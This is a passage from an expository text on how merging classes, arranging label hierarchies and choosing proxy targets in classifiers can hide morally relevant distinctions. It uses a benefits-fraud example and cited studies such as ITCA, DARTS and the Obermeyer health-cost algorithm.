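If the team merges "mistake" and "fraud" into "overpaid" in both the true labels and the model's answers, the four cells in the lower right become one, with 1,100 + 400 + 100 + 80 = 1,680 correct answers. Accuracy is now (8,000 + 1,680)/10,000 = 96.8%. Errors fall from 820 to 320, although the model has not changed. The report now shows 93.3% recall on "overpaid" instead of 40% recall on fraud.

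When a team merges two classes, the accuracy of an unchanged model rises by exactly the share of cases in which the model confused them. Here the gain is (400 + 100)/10,000, or five percentage points. Merging therefore raises accuracy most for the models that are worst at telling the two classes apart.

Merging classes can reverse a comparison between models. A second model might correctly label 7,900 correct files, 1,500 mistakes and 180 frauds, and never confuse mistake with fraud. Its accuracy would be 95.8% both before and after the merge, so it would beat the first model by four points with three labels but lose by one point with two. A team that looked only at the merged score would reject a model that finds 90% of frauds without accusing anyone who made an honest mistake.

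Averaging over classes doesn't solve the problem, because no average can include a class that the team has removed. The first model's average recall over the office's classes is 68.8% before the merge and 95.4% after it. People often recommend such averages because accuracy can be high even when a model does badly on small classes. In the complaints dataset, for example, a model that learns only the largest categories gets 54% accuracy but 0.13 on macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts every class equally.

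A team will usually retrain the model on the merged labels, and the new model may be better than the old one. To find out, the team can first merge the old model's answers in the same way and score them against the merged labels. If this raises the old model's accuracy from 91.8% to 96.8%, and the retrained model reaches 97.3%, only half a point of the total gain is an improvement in the model. The other five points come from relabelling.

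Given the costs used earlier, the office should not use the first model's three labels to hand out penalties. That would cost 400 × 10 + 120 × 4 = 4,480, against 800 for penalising nobody. Merging the labels and sending a neutral enquiry may well be better, but the evidence for that is in the three-class table. An office that saw only "96.8% accurate" might conclude that the model was accurate enough to use for penalties.

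### A published criterion for choosing merges

Accuracy is a poor guide to which classes a team should merge, since it reaches 100% when all of them have become one. Zhang and colleagues proposed information-theoretic classification accuracy, or ITCA, as a better one. If pₖ is the share of cases in class k and rₖ is the model's recall on that class,

ITCA = Σ (−pₖ log pₖ) · rₖ, taking the sum over the classes that remain.

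The weights −pₖ log pₖ add up to the entropy of the label set, which measures how much information the labels carry. Entropy is higher when there are more classes and when their sizes are more equal. Merging classes lowers the entropy and usually raises recall, so ITCA goes up only if the gain in recall outweighs the loss of information. ITCA is zero if all the classes are merged into one.

Trying every grouping is rarely practical, because each one needs a newly trained model. Eight classes with no natural order allow 4,139 groupings, and sixteen allow about ten billion. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a greedy search. It starts with the original classes, trains and tests a model for every permitted merger of two, keeps the merger with the highest ITCA, and repeats until no merger raises the score. They also tried a broader, slower search that follows up every merger that improves the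 score.

To test the criterion, they simulated 127 datasets with eight ordered labels, some of which were different names for the same class. Choosing the grouping with the highest ITCA recovered the true one in 120 datasets, while choosing by accuracy recovered it in only six or seven, depending on the learning algorithm. The greedy search did as well as trying all 127 groupings while examining only about 23 on average.

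One of the four ITCA applications shows that merging can improve a model as well as its score. The task was to predict how long 541 patients with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, would survive. ITCA merged the original twelve time intervals into seven. The rank correlation between the predictions and the patients' actual survival times, which the merging did not affect, rose from 0.655 to 0.686. This is a modest gain, given a standard error of about 0.018 on each figure.

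Another application used therapists' ratings of 3,078 patients with brain injuries, on a scale from 1 (total dependence on help) to 7 (complete independence). For using the toilet, ITCA merged level 3 with 4 and level 6 with 7, so the merged label no longer separates patients who are completely independent from those at level 6. That distinction may matter a great deal to a family deciding whether someone can live alone, but the formula has no term for the family's decision.

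In the benefits office, merging "mistake" and "fraud" raises the first model's ITCA from 0.39 to 0.45 (using natural logarithms), so by this criterion the labels should be merged. The same merge lowers the second model's ITCA from 0.50 to 0.44, so for that model they should stay separate. The second model with three labels also has a higher ITCA than the first model with two, which is the right order. Ranking the models by merged accuracy gave the wrong order. ITCA is better than accuracy for this purpose.

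However, the formula uses only class sizes and recall. It would give the same result if the 200 files were postal applications instead of frauds. Because fraud is rare, even perfect recall on it would add only 0.078 to the total, compared with 0.293 for mistakes. Zhang and colleagues recognise this gap and leave open how to protect classes that users consider important.

The ITCA method offers a partial remedy because its search considers only permitted mergers. When the researchers grouped mobile phone users by age and sex, they ruled out any merger of men with women. A team could likewise rule out every merger that fails the permissibility test and use ITCA to choose among the rest.

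### Five kinds of payment fraud

Merging classes can also distort the statistics an institution relies on. Card companies usually train fraud detectors on chargebacks, the records a bank creates when a cardholder disputes a payment. *Fraud Type Decomposition and the Observation-Mechanism Taxonomy* (Dhama, 2026) sorts more than thirty recognised types of payment fraud into five classes by how each is discovered.

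| Kind of fraud | Who deceives | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a stolen card or account | An outside criminal | The cardholder disputes the charge |
| False dispute of a genuine purchase | The cardholder | The cardholder disputes the charge |
| Invented identity that builds up credit, then defaults | Whoever invented it | The lender writes off the debt |
| Sham or colluding merchant | The merchant | The merchant's bank notices a pattern |
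| Scam in which the victim makes the payment | An outside criminal | The victim realises and reports it |

The cases in the first two rows produce the same kind of record, although the cardholder is a victim in the first and lying in the second. A bank that pools them uses the same label, "fraud", for customers it should refund and customers it should refuse. Dhama's classes separate the two, but they are meant for estimation and don't always show who is to blame. For instance, the second row includes purchases by family members, but a parent who disputes a child's purchase may be sincere.

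Dhama's main argument is about efficiency. Banks see only part of each kind of fraud, so an analyst who wants the total has to scale up from the cases on record. In Dhama's illustration, with assumed figures, the records capture half of all card theft but only 2% of fraud by invented identities. The paper presents a proof that estimating each class separately and adding the results is at least as precise as using one average rate, and puts the waste from pooling at about 36%. But by the paper's own formula, the separate estimates in the illustration would be less precise, because the variance bounds for the five classes add up to about 0.16, while the bound for the pooled estimate is 0.09.

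A better statistical reason to keep the classes apart is that the mix can change. Say there are 100 card thefts and 100 frauds by invented identities, and the records capture 50 and 2 of them. The average capture rate is 26%, and 52/0.26 gives the correct total of 200. Next year the invented-identity frauds double to 200 and, at the same capture rates, the records show 50 and 4. The pooled estimate is 54/0.26, or about 208, which misses nearly all of the increase to 300. Separate estimates give the correct total, 50/0.5 + 4/0.02 = 300, though they are noisier because each recorded invented-identity fraud represents 50 actual ones.

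Splitting classes further isn't always worthwhile. Dhama finds little benefit in dividing card theft into online fraud, lost cards and account takeovers, because victims notice and report all of these in much the same way.

### When a merge is right, and what to report with it

Some categories are duplicates. In April 2017 the American regulator reworded its complaint form, and the dataset kept both the old and new category names. "Incorrect information on credit report" had about 7,600 examples and "Incorrect information on your report" had 7,200. Merging such pairs reduced the number of categories from 153 to 120, and the difference between the names could not have affected how anyone was treated.

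The model had confused those two categories more often than any others. In the benefits office, the model confuses "mistake" and "fraud" most often. A confusion table therefore can't show whether two labels mean the same thing or whether the model has failed to learn a real difference. Someone has to read the definitions and look up what the institution does in each case.

Merging is also right when no action depends on the difference between the categories, which is what the permissibility test checks. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) mentions earlier research on moral language that merged each virtue with the corresponding vice, such as loyalty with betrayal. The merged label is good enough for counting how often people bring up loyalty, but it can't be used to tell praise from blame.

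Teams can also examine whether their annotators' disagreements have practical consequences. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed the cases in which two annotators had answered a question about a patient differently, and sorted them partly by whether the difference would change a clinical decision. A merge does little harm if almost none of the disagreements would change what happens to anyone. In the caseworkers' table, all 20 disagreements between "mistake" and "fraud" would change what happens to someone.

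A team that merges classes should publish enough information for others to judge the merge, whatever the reason for it. For the benefits office, this information could fit in a short table, with the full three-class confusion table attached.

| What to report | Entry for the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Labels merged | "Mistake" and "fraud" became "overpaid" |
| Reason | Caseworkers barely beat chance on intent (kappa 0.09), and the model labelled 400 honest claimants as frauds |
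| Accuracy of the same model | 91.8% with three labels, 96.8% with two |
| Recall that no longer appears | Fraud 40%, honest mistake 69% |
| Actions affected | Penalties: the label cannot justify one, so a caseworker must establish intent first |

*Canonical Procedural Actions* uses one label whenever a shop assistant program asks a customer for input, whether it is asking which option the customer wants or asking permission to go ahead. Two separate runs of a language model agreed on all 72 uses of that label, but the paper warns that the label alone cannot show that the customer authorised anything. The paper also links each label to the messages behind it, so that a later version can split the label again.

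A team that never collected fine labels can still make a small confusion table. If caseworkers established intent in a random sample of 200 overpaid files, they would expect to find about 22 frauds, enough for a rough idea of what the merged label contains. The medical experts in the *CQA-Eval* study got comparable results at half the cost by annotating only part of the material in detail. The office should keep the sample's fine labels in its test data even if the model never uses them, because without them nobody can measure how the system treats the two groups.

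## Training on broad classes first and narrow ones later

Merging classes can be temporary. A team can arrange the narrow labels it has in a tree under the broad classes. It can then train a model on the broad classes while narrow labels are scarce and add the narrow decisions later. Whether this protects a morally relevant distinction depends on how the tree is arranged and whether anyone builds the later stage.

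### Labels arranged in a tree

Cole, Wilber and colleagues (2022), in *On Label Granularity and Object Localization*, define a label hierarchy as a tree with a single root. Its end points, or leaves, are the labels in the dataset, and each link means "is a kind of". The benefits office's tree has three leaves:

- Any file
  - Payment correct
  - Overpaid
    - Honest mistake
    - Fraud

Coarsening a label means replacing it with its parent. Cole and colleagues write cₖ for the operation that moves a label k steps towards the root, so c₁(fraud) = overpaid and c₂(fraud) = any file. Applying c₁ to every mistake and fraud label produces the merge discussed in earlier sections. The team can't recover the original labels from the coarse ones alone, so it has to store both.

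Cole and colleagues also require that no label in a coarsened dataset be a broader category that includes another label. If some caseworkers labeled fraud files "overpaid" and others labeled them "fraud", both would be right, but an ordinary classifier would learn to treat the two labels as mutually exclusive.

Coarse labels are sometimes the better choice. Cole and colleagues trained models to locate animals in photographs using labels that only named the animal. Training on broader biological groups instead of species raised the score of a standard method by 5.1 points, and a model trained on broad labels matched the usual result with about a fifteenth as many labels. The model only had to output a box around the animal, which doesn't require knowing its species.

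### A broad decision, then a narrow one

In coarse-to-fine classification, a model makes the broad decision first and a narrow decision follows within the chosen branch. The office's first model would separate overpaid files from correct ones, and a second would separate fraud from mistake among the overpaid. The probabilities multiply along the path:

P(fraud) = P(overpaid) × P(fraud | overpaid).

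Training on broad classes first is appealing because broad labels are easy to collect. Most people can tell a bird from a butterfly, but naming the species takes an expert. Jain, Karthik and Gandhi (2023), in *Test-Time Amendment with a Coarse Classifier for Fine-Grained Classification*, trained one model to recognise 1,010 species and another to recognise the 72 genera they belong to, then multiplied each species' probability by that of its genus. This reduced the error rate on species from 36.4% to 35.3%. Combined with other techniques for scarce labels, the method recovered 86% of full performance with 0.5% of the species labels. Using separate models has an advantage, because training on broad classes can reduce accuracy on narrow ones. Garg, Sani and Anand (2022), in *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity*, saw this in their first experiments, as earlier researchers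 had.

Starting with broad classes can work well if someone later collects the narrow labels. Suppose the office launches its broad model in spring and schedules the intent model for autumn, once caseworkers have labelled enough files. The broad model scores well. Penalty notices still have to go out, so a manager has them sent to everyone the model labels "overpaid" until the second model is ready. By autumn the team has moved on to other work, and the intent model hasn't been built. The office now penalises people who made honest mistakes, although nobody decided that intent was irrelevant.

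The narrow stage is the most likely to be delayed, because it has the fewest examples and the lowest expected score, and leaving it out doesn't lower the reported accuracy. Until the narrow stage is in service, the office can protect itself with a rule that "overpaid" may trigger only actions that the policy permits for everyone in that category.

Designers can also end a branch early because they have too little data. In *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*, Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) built a tree of 34 classes for insects and arachnids filmed on German grassland. They decided how far to extend each branch based on the number of labelled images and how alike the animals looked. Wasps were labelled by family, but grasshoppers and crickets only by order, a much broader group. These criteria are sensible for counting insects, but a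 benefits office that followed them would stop at "overpaid" and not separate fraud from mistakes, because it has only 200 fraud files and the two look much alike.

The broad stage can also fail, even when its overall accuracy is high. Mahfoud and colleagues' model was 98.8% accurate at the top level, which separates insects from arachnids, but it recognised only about 16% of the arachnids and labelled the rest as insects.

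### Trading detail for accuracy

A tree also lets a classifier return the category above two leaves when it can't tell them apart. *Hedging Your Bets* (Deng, Krause and colleagues, 2012) introduced a method that automatically chooses the level of detail for image recognition with thousands of categories.

They count an answer as correct if it is the true leaf or any category above it. Under that rule, a system that returns "any file" for all 10,000 files is 100% accurate and tells the office nothing. To discourage this, Deng and colleagues give each correct answer a reward equal to the information it carries:

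r = log₂(leaves in the whole tree) − log₂(leaves under the answer).

In the office's tree, a correct answer earns a reward of 0 for "any file", 0.58 for "overpaid" and 1.58 for a leaf. A wrong answer earns 0. The Dual Accuracy Reward Trade-off Search (DARTS) algorithm is designed to earn the highest average reward while keeping accuracy at or above a chosen target, such as 90%.

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the leaves and convert its scores into probabilities.
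2. Give each broader category the sum of the probabilities of the leaves below it.
3. For each case, choose the category with the highest reward × probability. If the accuracy on held-out cases meets the target, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the same bonus λ to every category's reward and choose the category with the highest (reward + λ) × probability.
5. Adjust λ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values until the accuracy just meets the target.

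Suppose a file has probabilities of 0.10 for "correct", 0.55 for "mistake" and 0.35 for "fraud", so the probability of "overpaid" is 0.90. With no bonus, "mistake" has a higher expected reward than "overpaid", 0.87 against 0.53. Once the bonus λ passes about 1.0, "overpaid" has the highest, and above about 5.3 "any file" does. A larger bonus makes the rewards more nearly equal, so the choice depends more on probability than on detail. Deng and colleagues proved that the search finds the best possible trade-off as long as the probabilities vary smoothly from case to case instead of bunching at particular values.

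On a set of 1,000 image categories, an ordinary classifier was right 41.5% of the time. With a target accuracy of 90%, DARTS returned one of the 1,000 specific categories for 28% of the images, a broader category for 55%, and the root, which covers every category, for 17%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from less specific answers, and someone who saw only the 90% figure would not know how often the system had given a specific category.

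*Hierarchical Selective Classification* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2024) uses a simpler rule called Climbing. It adjusts the leaf probabilities to make them more reliable, starts at the most probable leaf, and moves up one parent at a time until the probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the rule moves the file above from "mistake" at 0.55 to "overpaid" at 0.90 and stops. Raising the threshold can never turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, because the rule only moves to categories that contain the previous answer. Goren and colleagues also give a procedure for finding a threshold that meets a target accuracy with high probability, and their method can reach some trade-offs that DARTS can't.

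They measure detail by coverage, which is 0 at the root and 1 at a leaf:

coverage = 1 − log(leaves under the answer)/log(leaves in the whole tree).

For one image model, a threshold of 0.77 cut the error rate from 13% to 4% while average coverage fell from 1 to 0.8.

The motivating example is a brain scan for which a model gives each of three malignant tumour types a probability of 0.33. A classifier that can only name a type or abstain would abstain, but one that can return a broader class answers "malignant" with 99% confidence, and doctors can act at once. This works because every malignant tumour needs urgent attention. "Overpaid" is much less useful to an office deciding on penalties, because the two narrower classes under it require opposite treatment.

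Neither score shows this difference. Suppose the office's system returns "correct" for all 8,200 correct files and "overpaid" for the other 1,800. Its accuracy is 100% by the tree's rule, and its average coverage is 0.89, because "overpaid" has a coverage of 0.37 and most files are correct. Yet it hasn't separated any frauds from mistakes. To see this, the office would have to check how often the system returned a leaf for each true category, and it never did so for mistakes or frauds.

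### Scoring mistakes by distance in the tree

Ordinary accuracy treats all errors alike, but Garg and colleagues point out that for a self-driving car, confusing a car with a truck is far less serious than mistaking a pedestrian for road. *Making Better Mistakes* (Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) revived an older way of grading errors, which finds the lowest category in a category tree that contains both the true label and the predicted one. The height of that category above the leaves is the severity of the mistake. Well-known image classifiers had become far more accurate over the years, but by this measure their remaining mistakes were about as severe as before.

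Bertinetto and colleagues also changed the training objective to reduce severity. One of their methods splits the loss for a leaf into a term for each decision on the path to it. For a fraud file, that gives

loss = −λ₁ log P(overpaid) − λ₂ log P(fraud | overpaid).

The weights shrink by a constant factor at each step down the tree. On 608 image categories, a factor of about 0.61 reduced average severity from 6.97 to 6.58 but raised the error rate from 31.6% to 37.2%. In the office's tree, the same factor would make the decision about intent count for 61% as much as the decision about overpayment, although the penalty depends on intent.

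Jain and colleagues warn that averaging severity over mistakes alone can also mislead, because a model can lower that average by making many extra mild mistakes. In their comparison on the 1,010 species, one model had an average severity of 1.82, against 2.39 for ordinary training, but it got 75% of the images wrong instead of 36%. Averaging over all images, with each correct one counted as 0, reverses the ranking, with 1.36 for that model and 0.87 for ordinary training.

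A deeper problem is that the tree may not group classes by what matters. For example, a tree that arranges skin lesions by the type of cell they grow from puts melanoma, a dangerous cancer, with nevus, an ordinary mole, under "melanocytic" because both grow from pigment cells. Basal cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, is in a different branch.

A common score for such trees is hierarchical F1. It expands the true label and the predicted label into sets T and P, each containing the label and everything above it except the root, and measures their overlap:

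hierarchical F1 = 2|T ∩ P|/(|T| + |P|).

For a melanoma, T = {melanoma, melanocytic}. If the model predicts nevus, P = {nevus, melanocytic}. The sets share one member, so the score is 2 × 1/(2 + 2) = 0.5. If the model predicts basal cell carcinoma, the sets share nothing and the score is 0.

| A melanoma labelled as | Severity by height | Hierarchical F1 | Likely result for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
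| Nevus | 1 | 0.5 | Goes home with an untreated cancer |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 2 | 0 | Has the lesion biopsied or removed |

The first mistake scores as milder on both measures, though it is the only one that sends a cancer patient home. Including the root in the sets changes the scores to 0.67 and 0.33 but not their order.

Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026), in *GHiML*, also criticise hierarchical F1, but for penalising surplus predictions too little. They classify seafloor (benthic) photographs, which can each have several labels. In an example where one of three sibling labels is correct, a model that predicts all three siblings scores 0.67 on hierarchical F1, and one that predicts every leaf in the tree scores 0.44, because the extra labels share ancestors with the correct one. Their proposed score, which matches each true label to its nearest prediction and then penalises surplus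 predictions, gives 0.25 and 0.06 in the same two cases. On real photographs, one of their models predicted about ten labels per image where annotators had given 2.3, and it scored 0.39 on hierarchical F1 but 0.04 on the new measure.

The new score no longer rewards guessing widely, but it still treats mistaking a melanoma for a nevus as a smaller error than mistaking it for basal cell carcinoma. With one true label and one prediction, the score depends only on the distance between them, so the two mistakes again score 0.5 and 0 if both branches are equally deep. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that equal link lengths may not reflect real differences, and suggest that experts could weight the links by depth. Nevus would still be closer to melanoma than basal cell carcinoma is, because the path between the two cancers includes links at all the same depths, plus others. Distance is also symmetric,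 so missing a melanoma counts as no worse than mistaking a harmless mole for one and biopsying it unnecessarily.

### Measuring uncertainty at each branch

A single confidence figure doesn't show which decision is in doubt. Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, present a classifier that reports uncertainty separately at every branching point of a tree. At each one, a small component of the network produces an amount of evidence eₖ, zero or more, for each of the K options. In the standard setting, these amounts give a probability for each option and a figure called vacuity, which is high when there is little evidence of any kind:

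S = Σeₖ + K, pₖ = (eₖ + 1)/S, vacuity = K/S.

Suppose one file has evidence about intent of 3 for mistake and 1 for fraud, and another has 39 and 19. Both files get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, but the vacuity is 0.33 for the first and 0.03 for the second, because the first contains little evidence about intent and the second contains plenty on both sides. An office might ask the first claimant for documents and give the second file to an experienced caseworker. Multiplying along the path also shows how far down the tree the evidence reaches, although Liu and Zhuang caution that this profile is not a calibrated estimate of uncertainty.

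The tests of the method used photographs of skin lesions, with 40 narrow categories in a four-level tree, and of aircraft, with 100 variants grouped by family and manufacturer. The method was no more accurate on the narrowest labels than an ordinary classifier, but its mistakes were closer to the correct label. Among its errors on aircraft, 46.2% still had the right manufacturer, compared with 38.9% for the ordinary classifier. The effect on skin lesions was in the same direction but smaller. The method's confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, which matters for any rule that relies on a confidence threshold. On aircraft variants, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 8.8 percentage points, compared with 19.5 for the ordinary classifier.

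In the skin results, a single broad decision, the four-way choice at the top of the tree, accounted for 70–74% of all errors on the narrow labels. When Liu and Zhuang supplied the correct choice, accuracy on the narrow labels rose from about 57% to 79%.

To test training with mostly broad labels, they also replaced three-quarters of the narrow skin labels with the top-level category and compared three ways of training on the resulting labels. H²EDL trains only the decisions that a label covers, so a broad label trains the broad decision but not the narrower ones. An ordinary classifier must either spread a broad label evenly over all the narrow categories below it or discard the image.

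| With 75% of labels made broad | Loss in top-level accuracy (points) | Accuracy on narrow labels |
|---|---|---|
| H²EDL | 0.4 | 51.2% |
| Ordinary classifier, labels spread evenly | 3.7 | 37.6% |
| Ordinary classifier, images discarded | 3.8 | 52.0% |

This supports letting the office's caseworkers write "overpaid, intent undetermined" when that is all they know. Splitting such a label evenly between mistake and fraud would mean making up an answer. But the last column shows that the broad labels didn't help with the narrow decisions, since a model trained without them did just as well.

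The finding about severity depends on how the tree groups classes, because severity was measured by whether a mistake stays in the right branch. A tree arranged by cell type puts melanomas and moles in the same branch, so a method that keeps mistakes within the branch could cause some melanomas to be classified as moles.

### Designing the tree around the decision

The remedy is to group categories by the action they require. A clinic could replace the "melanocytic" category with a "malignant" one that contains melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, and put nevus under "benign". Classifying a melanoma as a nevus then scores 0 on hierarchical F1, while classifying it as a basal cell carcinoma scores 0.5. The "malignant" category would also pass the permissibility test if every lesion in it needed an urgent referral.

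The distinction that changes treatment should be near the top of the tree, because a system that moves up the tree when its confidence is too low loses the lowest distinctions first. Take a lesion with probabilities of 0.50 for nevus, 0.45 for melanoma and 0.05 for basal cell carcinoma, and a confidence threshold of 0.8. If the tree groups diagnoses by cell type, the system returns "melanocytic" with 95% confidence, which sounds reassuring but covers both a harmless mole and a cancer. If the tree groups them by treatment, neither "benign" nor "malignant" reaches the threshold, so the system returns the root, and the clinic knows that the system has not determined whether the lesion is malignant.

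A tree arranged by treatment may be hard for a model to learn, because it separates melanomas from moles, which look alike. When Bertinetto and colleagues shuffled the categories in their trees at random, mistakes became much more severe as measured on the shuffled trees. They concluded that the data may limit how well a tree designed for a particular application can work. A treatment tree is far from random, but training on it directly would probably still make the model somewhat worse. The team can avoid this by training on whichever tree gives the best leaf probabilities, then adding those probabilities up along the treatment tree when the system is in use.

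It can also leave distance out of the decision altogether and write down what each error costs. Garg and colleagues describe the standard method, conditional risk minimisation, which multiplies the cost of each possible error by its probability and chooses the option with the lowest total. Researchers usually fill in the costs from distances in the tree because, as Jain and colleagues note, setting a cost for every pair of classes is tedious. With 1,010 species there are more than a million ordered pairs. A benefits office has only a handful of costs to set, so it has no such excuse. Using the earlier costs of 10 for a wrongful penalty and 4 for an unpunished fraud, and assuming that an enquiry costs 0.3 and always settles intent, the matrix for an overpaid claimant is:

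| Action | If honest mistake | If fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the payment | 0 | 4 |
| Correct it and penalise | 10 | 0 |
| Correct it and ask for an explanation | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If an overpaid file has a 39% chance of being fraud, correcting the payment has an expected cost of 4 × 0.39 = 1.56, penalising has an expected cost of 10 × 0.61 = 6.1, and asking costs 0.3. Asking has the lowest expected cost whenever the chance of fraud is between 7.5% and 97%. Above 97%, penalising does, but the policy doesn't allow a penalty based on a probability. The office should therefore remove penalties from the system's options, because a system that minimises expected cost will break a rule expressed only as a cost whenever following it has a higher expected cost.

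Finally, the office needs an action for every answer the system can return, including the ones that mean "unsure".

| Answer | Action |
|---|---|
| Payment correct | No letter |
| Honest mistake | Correct the payment |
| Fraud | A caseworker starts the process for establishing intent |
| Overpaid | Correct the payment and ask for an explanation, with no presumption of fraud |
| Any file | A caseworker reads the file before anything changes |

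Without the last two rows, staff would have to improvise, and the existing penalty letter might be the easiest to send. The office should also count the unsure answers by type of claimant, because they may go mostly to one group. Mahfoud and colleagues' model returned a broader category whenever its confidence fell below 0.6. At the second level of the tree, its confidence was high enough to label 98% of the fly images but only 16% of the earwig images, which were much rarer in the data. If a benefits system behaved like this, claimants with unusual circumstances would receive most of the enquiries. The office should also make sure that it has enough staff to answer the replies.

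## Replacing the outcome that matters with one that can be measured

A team can keep every category it needs and still lose a distinction by choosing a poor proxy target. The team often reaches that proxy in several small steps, none of which looks like a change of goal.

### How a car loan project changed its target

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* follows one such series of steps at a large American e-commerce and media company, where one of its two authors worked as a data scientist from June to November 2017. That author conducted more than 50 interviews and wrote over 400 pages of notes. The project was for a subsidiary the authors call CarCorp, which collected the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans and sold these "leads" to dealers.

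CarCorp's project manager wanted better leads so that dealers would keep buying them. Some colleagues judged a lead by the person's salary, and others by whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Dealers have different rules, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve the loan. CarCorp processed almost two million leads in 2017, but few dealers told the company whose loans they had approved, so the data scientists concluded they could not do the matching.

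The team turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp had scores for about 10% of its leads and hoped to predict the rest. Without people's consent, it could not get exact scores from credit bureaus, so it relied on score ranges from other firms. These ranges didn't match, since one firm might use 476–525 and another 451–500. Business analysts then offered a shortcut. Market research and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the model only had to predict whether each person's score was above or below 500.

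The models did little better than a coin flip for the many people in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cutoff. Free tax data didn't help. The team would have had to buy commercial data to find out whether it was useful, and decided not to. The project stopped two months later.

Each step had a sensible reason, but together they could exclude someone with a score of 480 whom one dealer would have accepted. The matching system would have sent her details to that dealer. The cutoff puts her in the same class as people whom no dealer would accept, so CarCorp might never pass her details on. By the end, the substitute had also changed how people described the goal. The project had begun with the question of what makes a good lead, but one analyst attributed the failure to the difficulty of telling different kinds of low credit score apart.

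Passi and Barocas don't conclude that matching was the fairer task. A matching model would learn the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudices, while a cutoff might introduce dealers to people they would have overlooked. The team did not explicitly debate these consequences, and chose its target much more on the basis of what data was available and how much it cost.

Guerdan and colleagues call this kind of change "swapping" and found several other ways that data scientists arrive at a target. One suggested predicting whether university applicants would earn a grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had used that target. Another combined two outcomes to measure students' "academic work ethic", defined as the gap between their actual grades and the grades their test scores predicted. Students with low scores on this measure were more willing to copy homework, which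 is some evidence that it tracks work ethic. But a student who works nights to pay the rent could have the same gap as one who doesn't bother to study, and a college should probably treat them differently.

### A health programme that predicted bills

Many American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use commercial algorithms to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. Unusually for outside researchers, they had its inputs, target and scores, along with the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients from 2013 to 2015.

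The algorithm used a year of insurance claims data, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their scores were in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But at the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

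The score could be accurate about cost but wrong about health because Black patients received less care for the same illnesses. Among patients with equal numbers of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but seeing a doctor can also require transport, time off work and trust, and doctors may treat Black patients differently. Patients with low costs therefore include both those who need little care and those who need a lot but don't get it. The programme was meant for people with great needs, so it should have treated these two groups differently, but predicting cost merged them.

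Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect on selection in two ways. In a simulation, they replaced healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and white patients at the threshold were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients in the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three models on the hospital's data, changing only the target, and looked at the 3% of patients each model ranked highest. In the table, "avoidable costs" are those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

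| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs lowered the share of costs captured by 4.4 percentage points and almost doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, to 26.7%. Someone choosing between the models by predictive performance would have seen modest differences and missed a large difference in which patients they selected. The 26.7% is well below the simulation's 46.5%, at least partly because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, whereas a model has to predict them.

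Doctors, who made the final decisions and could see more than the score, restored little, if any, of the lost distinction. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that chance could easily explain, while picking those with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%.

The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company and replaced only the algorithm's target, using one that combined health with cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

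Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a badly measured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds. One reason is that a team usually tests the model against the same proxy, so the test can't reveal the mistake.

### Predicting pain instead of the radiologist's grade

The hospital already had a better target in its records, but in other cases the better target has to come from the people affected. Emma Pierson and four colleagues, including Obermeyer and Mullainathan, studied one such case in 2021.

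Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a scale from 0 to 4, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, in which case psychological and social support could help. Or the grade might miss physical damage that drugs, physiotherapy or surgery could treat. A model trained to reproduce the grade couldn't show which explanation is right, because its predictions would leave out any damage that radiologists overlook.

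Pierson and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict the pain that patients reported, using 25,049 X-ray observations from 2,877 people, and tested it on 1,295 others. In the test group, Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade explained 9% of it. Among patients with the same predicted pain, the gap was 6.1 points, so the prediction explained 43%, or 4.7 times as much (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 11.8). The prediction also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grade did.

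Reported pain is an imperfect measure of damage, because stress can affect it too. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so stress could affect its score only if it left a trace in the image. The network might still have picked up a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain on that basis. The researchers found that its score predicted pain better than the grade did even within racial groups, which suggests that the score reflected something in the knee itself, though they couldn't say what.

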